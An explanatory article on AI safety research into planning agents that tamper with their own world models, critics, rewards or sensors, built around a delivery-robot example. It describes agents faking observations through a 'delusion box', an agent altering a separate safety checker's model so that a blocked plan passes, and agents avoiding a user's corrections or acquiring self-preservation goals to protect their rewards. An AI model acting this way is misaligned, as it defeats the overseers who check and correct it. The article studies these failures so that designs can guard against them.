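# Agents that tamper with their own world models to make bad plans look acceptable

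## How a planning agent judges plans, and what could be changed

A planning agent is a computer system that predicts the result of each of several plans, scores the predictions, and acts on the plan with the best score. Chess programs have long worked roughly this way, and researchers now build robots and software agents that learn from experience how to make these predictions.

A planning agent has to choose a plan before any results exist, so it predicts each plan's results and scores the predictions. It will therefore choose a harmful plan whenever the predictor or the scorer makes that plan look good enough. Usually this would be an ordinary mistake, but an agent that can modify its own workings might also cause the mistake by changing the predictor or the scorer until the plan passes. AI safety researchers disagree about whether a planning agent would ever have reason to do that. Much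 depends on whether the change is scored by the agent's original version or by the changed one.

### One planning cycle

The agent's world model predicts what will follow from its actions. *From language models to world models*, an article from CNIL, the French data-protection authority, describes a debate over whether a world model is something that understands the world or something that predicts its future. Planning requires prediction, whether or not the model also understands the world. The critic, or value function, scores the predicted outcomes. The planner searches for plans and picks one with a high score.

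At the start of each cycle, the agent uses sensor data to estimate the current state of the world. The planner then proposes sequences of actions. For each one, the world model predicts what would follow, often as several possible outcomes with their probabilities. The critic assigns a value to every outcome, and the planner keeps the sequence with the best predicted results. The agent then acts, but it need not carry out the whole sequence. In the design summarised in teaching slides from Rose-Hulman (2024), a US engineering college, it outputs only the first action. Finally, the agent learns by comparing what happened with what it predicted and adjusting the world model and the critic to reduce the difference.

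The design in those slides comes from the AI researcher Yann LeCun. LeCun (2022) draws it as a set of modules, including an actor that looks for action sequences, a world model that predicts future states, and a cost module that computes "discomfort". The agent minimises cost, which is equivalent to maximising value with the sign reversed. In more recent slides, LeCun (2026) states that agentic systems at the company AMI Labs use a world model to predict consequences and search for actions that accomplish a task. In his longer-term plan, the search runs "subject to safety guardrails". A guardrail that works on predicted outcomes is only as reliable as the predictions, which can come from a model that has learned mostly by watching. One such model, V-JEPA 2, learned from internet video and a small amount of robot data, according to the abstract of a 2025 paper reprinted in Language Log's *AMI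 not AGI?*.

In the simplest case the score of a plan is its expected value:

score(plan) = Σ P(outcome | plan) × value(outcome)

The sum runs over all the outcomes the world model considers possible, with probabilities from the world model and values from the critic. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, write the same idea as V = E_ξ[u | do(π)], where π is the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions), u is its utility, and ξ is its belief about which environment it is in. The expectation is over ξ, and the formula does not include μ, their symbol for the environment the agent is really in. An agent can therefore maximise V perfectly and still do badly if ξ is wrong.

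The critic can also be wrong, particularly when the agent has had to learn it. This is usually the case in model-based reinforcement learning, where an agent uses a learned world model to learn to act for reward. In Steven Byrnes's essay *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, the agent cannot check a hypothetical plan against the true reward function. It can only estimate that function from the rewards it receives. Byrnes pictures the learning process as a little demon that edits the agent's desires from outside. If the agent expected 10 points from a scenario and the reward turns out to be -5, the demon lowers the value of whatever the agent was thinking about at the time. The demon follows crude rules and doesn't understand the world, so the values the agent uses for planning may match the true rewards only loosely.

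### A robot and a weak floor

Suppose a robot has to deliver a parcel across a building. It can take a long route, S, which is safe and worth 6. It can also take a short route, B, over a weak floor. B is worth 10 if the floor holds and -90 if the floor collapses. The robot's world model puts the chance of collapse at 0.2, so B scores

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (-90) = 8 - 18 = -10

and the robot takes the long way round.

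Setting the collapse estimate to 0 raises B's score to 10, above S's, but makes the floor no stronger. If the floor actually gives way one time in five, a robot that keeps choosing B will average -10 per trip, 16 less than on the safe route, while its planner still scores B at 10.

A smaller edit would also work. For a collapse probability p, B scores 10 - 100p, which exceeds 6 as soon as p falls below 0.04. The robot would therefore cross the floor even if the edited model still showed a 3 per cent risk of collapse. Editing the critic could have the same effect without changing the world model. If p stays at 0.2 but the critic values a collapse at -5 instead of -90, B scores 8 - 1 = 7.

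Lowering the estimate can be legitimate. If builders reinforce the floor and the robot's estimate drops from 0.2 to 0.01 as a result, B scores 9 and the robot is right to take it. A change to the world model or critic counts as model tampering when the agent makes it and the resulting verdicts match real outcomes less well, so that a bad plan scores better.

### Why the agent can reach its own model

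The robot's 0.2 is stored as a pattern of charge in a memory chip, and the chip is in the same building as the floor. Most formal theories of rational choice leave out this seemingly obvious fact.

Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains the omission with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. Nothing he does in the game can alter his brain, so he can treat himself as an unchanging atom. Emmy is playing real life. She is inside the environment she is trying to improve, smaller than it, and made of the same kind of stuff. Because she has parts that her actions can rearrange, she can improve or damage herself. Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei dualistic and agents like Emmy embedded.

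The standard theoretical model of a planning agent is AIXI, an idealised agent with unlimited computing power that considers every computable environment it might be in. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes AIXI as a Cartesian dualist, meaning that its policy is fixed and no event in the environment can overwrite it. AIXI therefore has no action that would tamper with its own world model. To make such tampering possible in the model, Everitt and Hutter change the usual equations so that the agent's next policy depends on its present policy, the state of the world and the action it has just taken.

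Self-modification is any action by which an agent changes its own later beliefs, goals or way of choosing. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) models it by splitting every action into a part that affects the surroundings and a part that selects the policy or utility function for the next step. The category includes both a humanoid robot that plugs itself into a terminal to patch its code and a Mars rover that runs into a rock and damages its computer, so the change need not be intentional. Ordinary learning does not count, because an algorithm that revises its choices as data arrive is still following a single policy.

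That work makes two relevant simplifications. It assumes that the agent knows exactly what each self-modification would do to it, and its formal models cover changes to policy and utility while keeping the belief that predicts the next observation independent of any modification. The models can therefore represent a corrupted world model only indirectly, through the worse policy it would later produce.

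A fuller theory of embedded agents does not yet exist. Wyeth and Hutter review several attempts to embed AIXI. They favor a version that uses "reflective oracles", which let an agent reason about other agents as powerful as itself. This version still assumes unlimited computation, so they cannot tell how it would treat its own improvement. They also study a more direct fix, in which the agent predicts its own actions by the same rules as everything else. They prove that, for some sequences of actions, this agent fails to learn an environment that only returns each action as the reward. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) adds that the world may contain other agents like AIXI, but AIXI's list of possible environments does not include any that contain such agents.

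### Four ways a bad plan can come to look good

**The agent edits its own model.** The robot finds the stored collapse estimate and sets it to 0. This is literal model tampering, and it requires an embedded agent whose planner prefers making the edit to leaving the number alone. That preference is harder to produce than it sounds, because a robot that scores the edit with its present model predicts a walk over a dangerous floor. If it used the edited model instead, it would predict a safe short cut.

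**The agent finds a plan that its unchanged model misjudges.** Suppose the robot could also cross the weak floor close to the wall, where it has never been. Its model puts the risk there at 0.01, but the true risk is 0.3. The robot chooses this plan because it scores 9, but its real expected value is -20. This is model exploitation, which can happen without anyone altering the model. Alexei is as exposed to it as Emmy, since a player outside the game can still be wrong about the game. Searching more plans makes the problem worse. If the model badly underrates the danger of one plan in a thousand, a planner that considers ten plans has about a 1 per cent chance of finding one. A planner that considers ten thousand will find about ten, and will tend to rank them near the top. Demski and Garrabrant doubt that any set of starting beliefs can be trusted to spot the problems in proposals that a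 strong search has selected because they look good according to those beliefs.

**Learning shifts the model toward predictions that raise the plan's score.** Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) note in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that an agent's predictive model may change through tampering or simply through further training. Training that corrects the robot's estimate against actual collapses will keep it near 0.2. But if training also adjusts the world model in whatever direction raises the planner's score, each such adjustment lowers p, because B's score is 10 - 100p. The estimate could then drift below 0.04 without the planner considering an edit. Here too the agent need not be embedded, because the training process changes the model from outside.

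**The agent alters a model that others use to check it.** In the cases so far, tampering misled the robot's own planner. Suppose instead that the planner gets 10 for a delivery and loses nothing if the floor collapses, because the robot's owner bears the damage. With an accurate view of the risk, it scores B at 8 and prefers it to S. But a separate safety check runs the original world model and critic, computes -10 for B, and blocks the plan. Setting the check's collapse estimate to 0 gets the plan through without making the planner's own predictions any worse.

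Demski and Garrabrant sketch a similar conflict inside a single agent. One subsystem tries to hold accurate beliefs, and another uses those beliefs to track how well it is doing. If the second becomes much more capable than the first, it may try to fool the first. They concede that treating the two as separate agents with their own goals is not very realistic. The idea is more realistic for a system that engineers have built from a planner and a checker. Such a system also violates a standard assumption of the formal work. The results in the reward-tampering paper by Everitt and colleagues require the predictive model to be private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's own actions, and a model that a supervisor consults before approving a plan does not meet that requirement.

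### What counts as some other kind of tampering

Reward tampering means influencing the process that produces the agent's reward instead of doing the intended task. The robot would do this by writing "parcel delivered" into its reward log without leaving the room. Input tampering means feeding false observations to the agent or its reward function while leaving both unchanged, as when the robot tapes a photograph of a sound floor over its camera. If an agent controls all its own inputs this way, the literature calls the setup a delusion box. Neither act changes the world model or the critic directly, but both could corrupt them when the agent learns from the false data.

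*Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) lists six parts an agent might tamper with: the reward signal, the function that computes it, the observation, the function that produces observations, the belief, and the routine that updates beliefs. Editing the belief or its update routine is tampering with the world model. The paper's example is a cleaning robot whose reward depends on how tidy it believes the room to be. The robot could write the belief that gives the highest reward into its own memory, or replace the update routine with one that produces that belief whatever the camera shows.

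## Why judging a change with the present model should block tampering

The delivery robot has to decide whether to edit its collapse estimate before the edit happens. At that moment the estimate is still 0.2, and the planner has only the unedited world model and critic to work with. Current-model evaluation means scoring a proposed change with these unedited parts. A robot that does this should turn the edit down, for the following reasons:

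1. The planner considers the plan "set the collapse estimate to 0, then choose a route".
2. The unedited world model predicts what the robot will do after the edit. The planner will then compute 10 for the short route B and 6 for the long route S, so it will take B.
3. The unedited model also predicts what will happen on B, where it still puts the chance of collapse at 0.2.
4. The unedited critic still values a collapse at -90, so the whole plan scores -10, the same as B without the edit.
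5. Leaving the estimate alone and taking S scores 6, so the planner drops the edit.

The edit would make B look good to the planner later, but B looks bad to the planner now, when it is choosing whether to make the edit. This argument assumes that the agent scores the edit with its present model and foresees how the edit will change its later choices, but an agent can lack either ability.

The same argument comes up in online debates about whether a planner would try to fool its own value function. Suppose an agent wants a million dollars. It could rewrite its memory, or feed its sensors false data, so that it later believes it has the money. But while it is planning, an accurate world model predicts a future in which the agent has fooled itself and is no richer. The present value function gives that future a low score, even though the altered one would later give it a high score. This reasoning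 does not rule out bad plans if the present value function already rates counterfeit notes as highly as real ones. That agent can print the notes without tampering with itself, so the problem is model exploitation.

### From the Gödel machine to goal preservation

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a machine that can rewrite any of its own code and is designed to evaluate each rewrite with its current model. The machine starts with a program for acting in the world, which can be an ordinary learning algorithm, and a program that searches for proofs. It carries out a rewrite only after the search program finds a proof that making the rewrite now gives higher expected utility than leaving the code alone. The proofs start from axioms about the hardware, the initial code, the environment and the utility function, and they account for the time spent searching.

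"Leaving the code alone" includes everything the unmodified machine might do later, such as finding a better rewrite, so a rewrite has to be better than waiting for another one as well as better than never changing the code. Schmidhuber concludes that any rewrite that passes this test is the best one available, given the axioms and the machine's resources.

If the delivery robot were a Gödel machine with an axiom that put the collapse risk at 0.2, it would have to prove that setting the estimate to 0 raises expected utility before making the change. From that axiom, it could prove that the change lowers expected utility. Because the machine never runs a rewrite without a proof, it has to pass up improvements that it cannot prove useful. Some true statements will be unprovable, by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, in any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic. The proofs also don't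 guarantee that the axioms are true, so a machine with a false axiom about the floor could prove that a harmful rewrite was useful.

Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, drops the requirement for proof and makes a much broader prediction. He expects sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design to have certain tendencies, including goal preservation, unless something explicitly counteracts them. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a conference talk, gives the example of an agent that loves books. A mutation, or a suggestion from an arsonist, might give this agent the goal of burning them. Judged by the agent's current goals, this change would ruin everything it did afterwards, so the agent has a strong reason to prevent it.

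Omohundro allows three exceptions. A peculiar utility function might reward its own replacement, for example by counting the time during which the stored function equals zero. A utility function might take up so much storage that the agent gains by deleting parts it never expects to use. The third, which he credits to Carl Shulman, involves conflict with other agents. An agent might give itself a desire to take revenge even when doing so harms it, then show its new preferences to its opponents to deter them from attacking. Here the change scores well under the present utility function because other agents can see it.

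### Three ways to score a self-modification

Omohundro's argument was informal, and Everitt and colleagues set out to find which agents it applies to. Using their model, in which an action can also select the agent's next policy or utility function, they compare three rules for scoring an action a after a history h:

Hedonistic: Q(h, a) = E[u_next(h′) + γ V(h′, π)]

Ignorant: Q(h, a) = E[u_now(h′) + γ V(h′, π)]

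Realistic: Q(h, a) = E[u_now(h′) + γ V(h′, π_next)]

Here h′ is the history after the action and the next observation, and E averages over observations using the agent's present belief. V is the value of the rest of the future. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later utility count for less. The agent has the utility function u_now when it chooses, and its action installs u_next. π is the policy being evaluated, and π_next is the policy the agent will actually follow after the action. The ignorant and realistic rules score every later step with u_now, whereas the hedonistic rule scores each step with the utility function the agent has by then.

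The running example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface. It types its moves and receives a reward between 0 and 1, which its utility function returns. Its designer wants it to find good moves, but a bug in the interface lets the agent type a command instead of a move and replace its utility function with one that always returns 1.

A hedonistic chess agent types the command that installs the constant function, which values every step at 1. Everitt and colleagues prove in Theorem 14 that a policy of always installing this function is optimal under the hedonistic rule. No step can be worth more than 1, so the total after the change, 1 + γ + γ² + ... = 1/(1 - γ), is the highest value any policy can have. The agent's chess moves no longer affect its score. Everitt and colleagues warn that, in the worst case, the agent would then care only about surviving to keep collecting high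 scores, and people might find the agent hard to stop.

An ignorant agent has no reason to type the command or to avoid it. It scores the future with its present utility function, so it still values winning. But it also predicts its later moves from its present policy, so it expects to keep playing good chess after the command. By Theorem 15, the ignorant rule gives the same value to two policies that differ only in which self-modification they make at one step, because nothing in the calculation depends on that modification. Such an agent could wreck its own program by accident. Everitt and colleagues expect this rule in agents built on the assumption that actions never affect the agent itself, like the video-game player Alexei in *Embedded Agency*.

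The realistic agent foresees that it would have no reason to choose good moves with the constant utility function. It scores the resulting losses with its present utility function, which still counts wins, so it doesn't use the command.

Theorem 16 generalises this. Suppose the initial policy is optimal under the realistic rule, and let the agent replace its policy as often as it likes. Then at every later time t, after any sequence of observations and the actions the agent has actually taken,

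Q₁(h, π_t(h)) = Q₁(h, π₁(h))

where Q₁ is the realistic value computed with the original utility function. In words, whatever policy the agent has by then, its next action is as good by the original standard as the one its original policy would have chosen.

The proof is by induction over time steps. Suppose the agent's current policy is optimal, and the agent considers a successor that would act badly after some possible observation. Keeping the current policy would do at least as well after every observation and strictly better after that one. The agent's belief gives every observation positive probability, so the bad successor has a strictly lower expected value, and an optimal agent would not choose it. The successor it does choose is therefore also optimal, and the same reasoning applies at the next step.

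Under the theorem, the agent can still modify itself, for example by installing a faster program that makes the same choices. The utility function does not need a penalty for self-modification, which might have blocked useful changes along with harmful ones. Hibbard (2012) had earlier proved a weaker result in *Model-based Utility Functions*, that an agent will keep its policy if it changes policy only for a strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues point out that this is true even of ignorant agents, because every change is a tie for them. Theorem 16 holds however the agent breaks ties.

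### The three verdicts on the robot's edit

The paper's hedonistic agents change their utility functions, but the same rule extends naturally to a world model: let the edited model do the scoring. For the robot's plan to set its collapse estimate to 0, the three rules then give these results:

| Rule | Route it expects to take after the edit | Collapse risk used in scoring | Score with the edit | Score without it | Verdict |
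|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Hedonistic | B | 0 | 10 | 6 | Makes the edit |
| Ignorant | S | 0.2 | 6 | 6 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | B | 0.2 | -10 | 6 | Refuses |

The ignorant robot doesn't want the edit, but it would make it for almost any side benefit. If overwriting the estimate freed some memory worth 0.01, the edit would score 6.01 and the robot would choose it. The robot would then cross the weak floor, even though it had scored the edit on the assumption that it wouldn't. The realistic robot would make the edit only for a side benefit worth more than 16.

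Editing the critic so that a collapse counts as only -5 gives the same pattern. The hedonistic rule scores that edit at 7 and accepts it. The realistic rule scores it at -10 because it still evaluates the trip over B with the old value.

Many learning algorithms do not use the realistic rule. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists three conditions for the result. The agent must use a model to evaluate future scenarios with its current utility function, it must predict how a modification will affect its later policy, and the reward function must not favour the modification. Model-free agents learn which actions lead to high reward without predicting the actions' outcomes, so they fail the first condition. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, values each action as if the agent will act optimally from then on, so it fails the second. An agent that learns its reward function might fail the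 third, since the reward function it learns could favour the modification.

### How much the theorem guarantees

Theorem 16 measures success by the agent's own belief about the world and its initial utility function. The realistic value is defined as the expected utility when the agent correctly predicts its own later behaviour, and Everitt and colleagues call it "nearly tautological" that agents maximising it perform well by that measure. The theorem therefore shows that the agent will stay faithful to its present model, but not that the model is right about the floor.

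The theorem also covers only situations that the agent can reach by its own choices. A later policy may contain terrible instructions for situations that should never come up, because those instructions don't affect its calculated score. Suppose the robot lowers its collapse estimate from 0.2 to 0.05. B then scores 5, so the robot still takes S, and the edit scores the same as doing nothing. Now suppose the long route is sometimes closed, and the robot can stay where it is for a score of 0. It would stay put under its old estimate, which gives B a score of -10, but would cross the weak floor under the new one. If the present model gives a closure a probability of 0.01, the edit lowers the expected score by 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, and the robot refuses it. If the model treats a closure as impossible, the edit looks harmless. The proof avoids this problem by giving every observation some probability,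 but a practical world model may leave some possibilities out.

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) describes the protection in similar terms. Successors with a different reward function score lower when they start acting differently from the current agent, which discourages the agent from creating them. But the protection is not absolute, and the paper includes simulations in which the agent fails to preserve its reward function.

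Theorem 16 also requires the agent to optimise perfectly. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, studied agents that fall short of the best available value by at most a small amount ε. Without self-modification, an agent that stays within ε in every situation goes on doing so. With self-modification, its expected loss at step t can grow to

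min(ε / γ^(t-1), 1/(1 - γ))

The bound grows over time because of discounting. A loss of size δ at step t counts for γ^(t-1) × δ at the start, so an agent that tolerates small errors today may install a successor that makes large ones later. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.01 at the first step, about 0.1 at step 23 and about 1 at step 45. From step 67 onward it is 10, the most the agent can lose. This is a worst case, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every such agent would do this badly. Setting ε to 0 recovers Theorem 16.

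By contrast, an agent that optimises perfectly but has a slightly wrong belief makes no change that looks harmful by that belief, so its worst-case loss does not grow over time. If its predicted probabilities are never off by more than 0.01, then with γ = 0.9 it can lose at most about 1.65 of the possible 10 points at any step. This bound is reassuring for world models that are accurate everywhere, but it quickly becomes useless as the error grows. Once the error reaches about 0.11, the bound allows the loss of all 10 points, and the delivery robot's estimate for the untested path by the wall was off by 0.29.

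### Does the argument extend to the world model?

None of these theorems is directly about an agent that edits its world model. Everitt and colleagues assume that beliefs are modification-independent, meaning that the agent makes the same predictions after any two histories with the same outward actions and observations, even if its self-modifications differed. Tětek and colleagues keep this assumption.

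Still, it seems possible to treat a change of belief as a change of later policy. This is an inference from the 2016 model, and the paper does not state it as a result. Suppose an edit replaces the belief ρ with ρ′ and leaves the utility function and the planning method alone. From then on, the agent takes whichever action scores best under ρ′:

π′(h) = the action a that maximises Q(h, a) computed with ρ′

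This rule maps histories to actions, which is all the paper requires of a policy. The model can therefore represent "install ρ′" as "install π′", provided the agent can select π′. Everitt and colleagues already treat changes of utility this way for ignorant and realistic agents, representing a new utility function by its optimal policy. If the same step is valid for beliefs, Theorem 16 applies, and an optimal realistic agent will install ρ′ only if the resulting choices are as good under ρ as the ones it would otherwise have made.

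Lemma 19 in the paper shows that for every policy that modifies itself, there is an ordinary policy that takes the same outward actions without any modification and has the same realistic value. For the robot, "edit the estimate, then take B" has the same value as "take B", which is -10. The edit gives the robot no new routes, so under the present model, no plan that includes the edit can score higher than the best plan without it.

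This works only if the agent uses ρ′ solely to predict its own later choices, and uses ρ to predict and score what those choices lead to. If it uses ρ′ for the outcomes as well, the robot gets the hedonistic score of 10 again. The agent must also predict correctly what a planner running on ρ′ would do, and a real agent could get this wrong.

Modification-independence is also a stronger assumption for beliefs than it first appears, because a person or another program might read the robot's world model and act on what it contains. Everitt and colleagues call the assumption mainly technical, and reasonable if the agent's internals have some integrity, so that observations from the environment cannot depend on self-modifications. If the building's manager pays a bonus worth 20 to any robot whose memory lists no dangerous floors, the present model scores the edit followed by B at -10 + 20 = 10.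 The robot makes the edit even though it still expects the floor to collapse one time in five. If it can restore the old estimate after the inspection, it does better by taking S, for a total of 26. As in Omohundro's revenge example, the change is worthwhile because of its effect on an observer.

### Refusing edits without refusing to learn

A rule that rejects changes to the world model might also stop the agent from improving it. Suppose builders reinforced the floor overnight, reducing the true risk to 0.01, but the robot has seen no sign of the work. If someone offers to set its estimate to 0.01, the present model predicts that the robot will take B and scores the change at -10. The robot would refuse this correct edit just as it refuses the false one, because it judges both using its present estimate of 0.2.

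In connection with his own theorem, Hibbard notes that an agent cannot use its existing prediction model to look ahead and evaluate a more accurate one. It has to learn the better model from its history of actions and observations. In the formal framework, this kind of learning is already part of the belief, which takes the whole history as input, so new evidence changes the predictions without any self-modification.

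An agent that judges plans with its present model can still choose to gather evidence. Suppose the robot's 0.2 is the probability that the floor is rotten, and that a rotten floor will certainly collapse while a sound one will not. A free and reliable inspection would let the robot take B when the floor is sound and S when it is rotten. The plan to inspect first scores 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 9.2, well above 6, so the robot would choose to inspect the floor even though it refuses to have its estimate overwritten.

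The robot would not always look, however. It looks here because it loses nothing by looking and expects the result to be useful. Some learning methods make an agent try actions that seem inferior, in case its world model is wrong about them. Everitt and colleagues note that these methods usually lower expected utility as the agent calculates it, so a realistic agent may modify itself to stop exploring and could then be stuck with a wrong world model. Such an agent will also resist designers trying to correct a badly specified utility function. By the same reasoning, if the robot could keep its engineers away from its memory without losing much, it would have a reason to do so even when they had come to enter the right number.

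## Tampering with rewards, with sensors and with beliefs

Current-model evaluation discourages only changes that score badly under the agent's present value function. If that function scores the agent's observations rather than the state of the world, false observations can score very well. An accurate world model will predict this, so the agent may arrange to receive false observations without changing its world model or critic.

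### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) formally models this possibility. It splits the agent's surroundings into an inner environment, which contains the task, and a delusion box between the inner environment and the agent's senses. At each step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and a program for the box. The inner environment produces an observation, the box runs the program on it, and the agent receives the result. At the start, the box passes observations through unchanged.

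They compare four agents based on AIXI. The agents differ only in what they value and how they weight the future.

| Agent | What it values | Uses the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward signal in its observations | Yes, to set the reward to its maximum of 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that satisfy a fixed test, the sooner the better | Yes, to produce those observations |
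| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Yes, to make its observations predictable |
| Knowledge-seeking | Observations that rule out possible environments | Not consistently |

The agents have to discover the box by exploring. Let P be the probability that the reinforcement-learning agent gives to the box's existence, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects if the box exists and it doesn't use it. Programming the box to output 1 is worth at least P. Ignoring the box is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 - P), because no reward exceeds 1 even in a world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box once

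P > 1 / (2 - r̄)

or possibly earlier. With r̄ = 0.5 the threshold is 2/3, and with r̄ = 0.9 it is about 0.91. An agent that does well at its real task may hold out for longer, but more exploration can push P past any threshold below 1.

The goal-seeking agent will use the box at much lower values of P. The value of reaching its goal halves with every step of delay, so if the box can fake success in 3 steps and the real task takes 10, the agent will use the box once P exceeds 2^(3-10), or 1/128.

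The knowledge-seeking agent mostly avoids the box because the output comes from the agent's own program, so the agent learns little from it about the inner environment. Ring and Orseau argue this for an agent that already knows the true environment and expect a learning agent to behave similarly. Practical curiosity rewards are less reassuring. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave a curiosity-driven agent a "noisy TV" and an action that changed the channel. Changing the channel gave the agent curiosity reward without helping with the task, although agents sometimes still learned to pursue the task reward.

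In a footnote, Ring and Orseau note that the Gödel machine would not prevent an agent from using the box. The agent's current utility function already counts a faked reward as a reward. The agent tampers with its input without modifying itself, and it correctly predicts what the box will output, so it is not mistaken about the world.

Ring and Orseau then let the environment read and overwrite the agent's code. An agent with a delusion box now has only the program that keeps the box set to 1 to lose. They argue that, in a simplified case, the optimal reinforcement-learning agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to keep its code intact. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues similarly that, in future AI systems, the possibility of tampering later would be enough to give a reward maximiser a strong self-preservation goal and reasons to deceive people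 now. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that if the reward from tampering exceeds any genuine reward, an optimal agent will tamper whenever it can, whatever it believes about the state of the world. All these arguments depend on the agent maximising the reward it will actually receive, and a designer can change that objective.

### How to read a causal influence diagram

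In the 2021 version of their reward-tampering paper, Everitt and colleagues examine several such designs with causal influence diagrams. In these diagrams, squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the quantities it maximises, and circles for everything else. A solid arrow means one thing may affect another. A dotted arrow into a square shows what the agent knows when it makes that decision.

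An agent has an instrumental goal to influence something if doing so is a means to more reward. This requires a path of arrows from one of its decisions, through that thing, to a diamond. If the delivery robot's reward program runs on a computer it can reach, its diagram contains both of these paths:

action → parcel's position → reward

action → reward program → reward

The designers want the robot to use only the path through the parcel's position. If they can remove the other path from what the robot maximises, the robot will have no reason to tamper with the reward program, however capable it becomes.

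If something affects the reward only through the agent's own later decisions, the agent's only reason to influence it is to make it more informative. For example, the robot might clean its camera lens because a clear picture helps it choose where to go.

The diagrams can rule out an instrumental goal but cannot prove that one exists, because an arrow shows only that an influence is possible. This is why Everitt and colleagues use "may" in some of their claims but not in others.

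### Rocks, diamonds and a reward function that changes

Their running example is a gridworld, a small simulated world of square tiles. The agent pushes rocks and diamonds around by walking into them, and its designer wants diamonds, but no rocks, in a goal area. At each step the agent receives

reward = D × (diamonds in the goal area) + K × (rocks in the goal area)

where D and K are each either +1 or -1. The intended values are D = 1 and K = -1, but the agent starts with them the wrong way round, so it gets reward for rocks. Walking over a tile that represents the user corrects both numbers. D and K also have a tile each, and standing on one of these flips the sign of that number.

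A standard reinforcement-learning agent maximises the rewards it will receive, so its best plan is to flip D to +1, keep away from the user, and collect everything. If it delivers two rocks and a diamond, it gets 3 per step, while the intended reward function would give it 1 - 2 = -1.

Current-reward-function optimization removes the incentive to flip D. The agent scores every predicted future state with the reward function it has now, much as the Gödel machine does. With K = 1 per rock and D = -1 per diamond, two rocks score 2, and adding a diamond lowers the score to 1, whatever value D has by then.

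The reward function can still change during the task, and the agent's later actions may then work against its earlier ones. For example, the agent might spend several steps pushing rocks into the goal area and later push them out to make room for diamonds. Everitt and colleagues call this time-inconsistency and compare agents that take it into account with agents that ignore it.

An agent that foresees the change behaves like the realistic agent in the 2016 paper on self-modification. It predicts that meeting the user would turn it into a diamond collector, an outcome its current reward function scores badly, so it avoids the user, leaves the parameter tiles alone, and gathers rocks. This protects its reward function from tampering, but it also prevents the user from correcting the function's errors.

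An agent can ignore the possibility that its reward function will change, and plan as though the present one will control all its later actions. Such an agent has no reason to seek or avoid the user's tile. When it crosses that tile, its reward function changes, and it gathers diamonds as intended. This result depends partly on the layout of the grid. The agent wouldn't make a detour to be corrected, and if a parameter tile lay on its shortest route, it might accidentally flip the sign of a reward parameter. Everitt and colleagues therefore say the choice of design depends on whether protecting the reward function from accidents matters more than letting the user change it.

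Their results for the agent that foresees the change require three assumptions:

- The reward function is private, so it cannot affect the world directly.
- It carries no information about how the world will behave.
- It rewards states of the world, and does not also reward having a particular reward function.

Under these assumptions, the agent's only possible instrumental goal for its reward function is to preserve it. The agent that ignores the change has no instrumental goal to influence the function, and this result needs only the privacy and state-based assumptions. The 2016 paper combined all three assumptions under the name modification-independence. Separating them makes the exceptions easier to find. For example, Omohundro's revenge example breaks the privacy assumption. If the user's reaction to a change would reveal something useful, an agent that foresees the change may make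 it to get that information.

Other designs let the agent plan for corrections. In direct learning, the agent treats the intended reward function as an unknown fact and the user's corrections as evidence about it. In the gridworld, this agent goes to a trustworthy user as soon as it can. However, it never observes the intended reward, so the designer has to specify how the user's behaviour relates to it. If the designer gets that relation wrong, the agent may ignore good corrections. A counterfactual agent works out which reward function it would have had if it had followed a harmless fixed policy, such as walking to the user and staying there, and maximises that function. Both agents have an incentive to learn more about their goal, and Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent might forcibly interrogate the user to do so.

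*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) also treats reward as evidence about a true utility function. It compares the agent's expected reward with its expected utility. The two should agree while the reward sensor works, but they differ if the agent fixes the sensor at 1. The paper uses this difference to define a condition under which it proves that the agent has no incentive to tamper with the sensor.

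### Rewarding an agent for what it believes

Even if the reward function is protected, an agent can still tamper with its input. In another version of the gridworld, the agent can see only four tiles, and its reward depends on how many diamonds appear in its latest view of the goal area. By stepping on a special tile, it can add a fake diamond to its view, like a picture taped to a camera lens. The best plan for a standard agent is to fill all four visible tiles with fakes and go to the goal area. Scoring this plan with the current reward function does not prevent the tampering, because that function rewards the appearance of diamonds.

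In his 2012 paper, Hibbard proposed computing utility from the agent's model of the world. The agent first learns a model q from its history h of actions and observations. It then calculates

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u(h, z)

where z is a possible history of the model's hidden states and the sum runs over all such histories. Observations now matter as evidence about z. If the delivery robot considers taping a picture of a delivered parcel over its camera, an accurate model predicts that the parcel will still be in the van and that the robot will have lost its view of it.

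Hibbard illustrates this with two very small worlds. In one, the agent sees two on-off variables and scores a point whenever it correctly names a third, which it can't see. The variables usually follow a fixed cycle, but at each step there is a 1 per cent chance of a slip. The agent can replace its observations with any values it likes, but it doesn't, because it would then miss the slips and guess less accurately. In the other world, the agent predicts a variable that it can see. It is certain of the next value on three steps out of four and guesses on the fourth, for an average score of 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875. Permanently faking its observations would reduce this to 0.5, so this agent doesn't fake them either.

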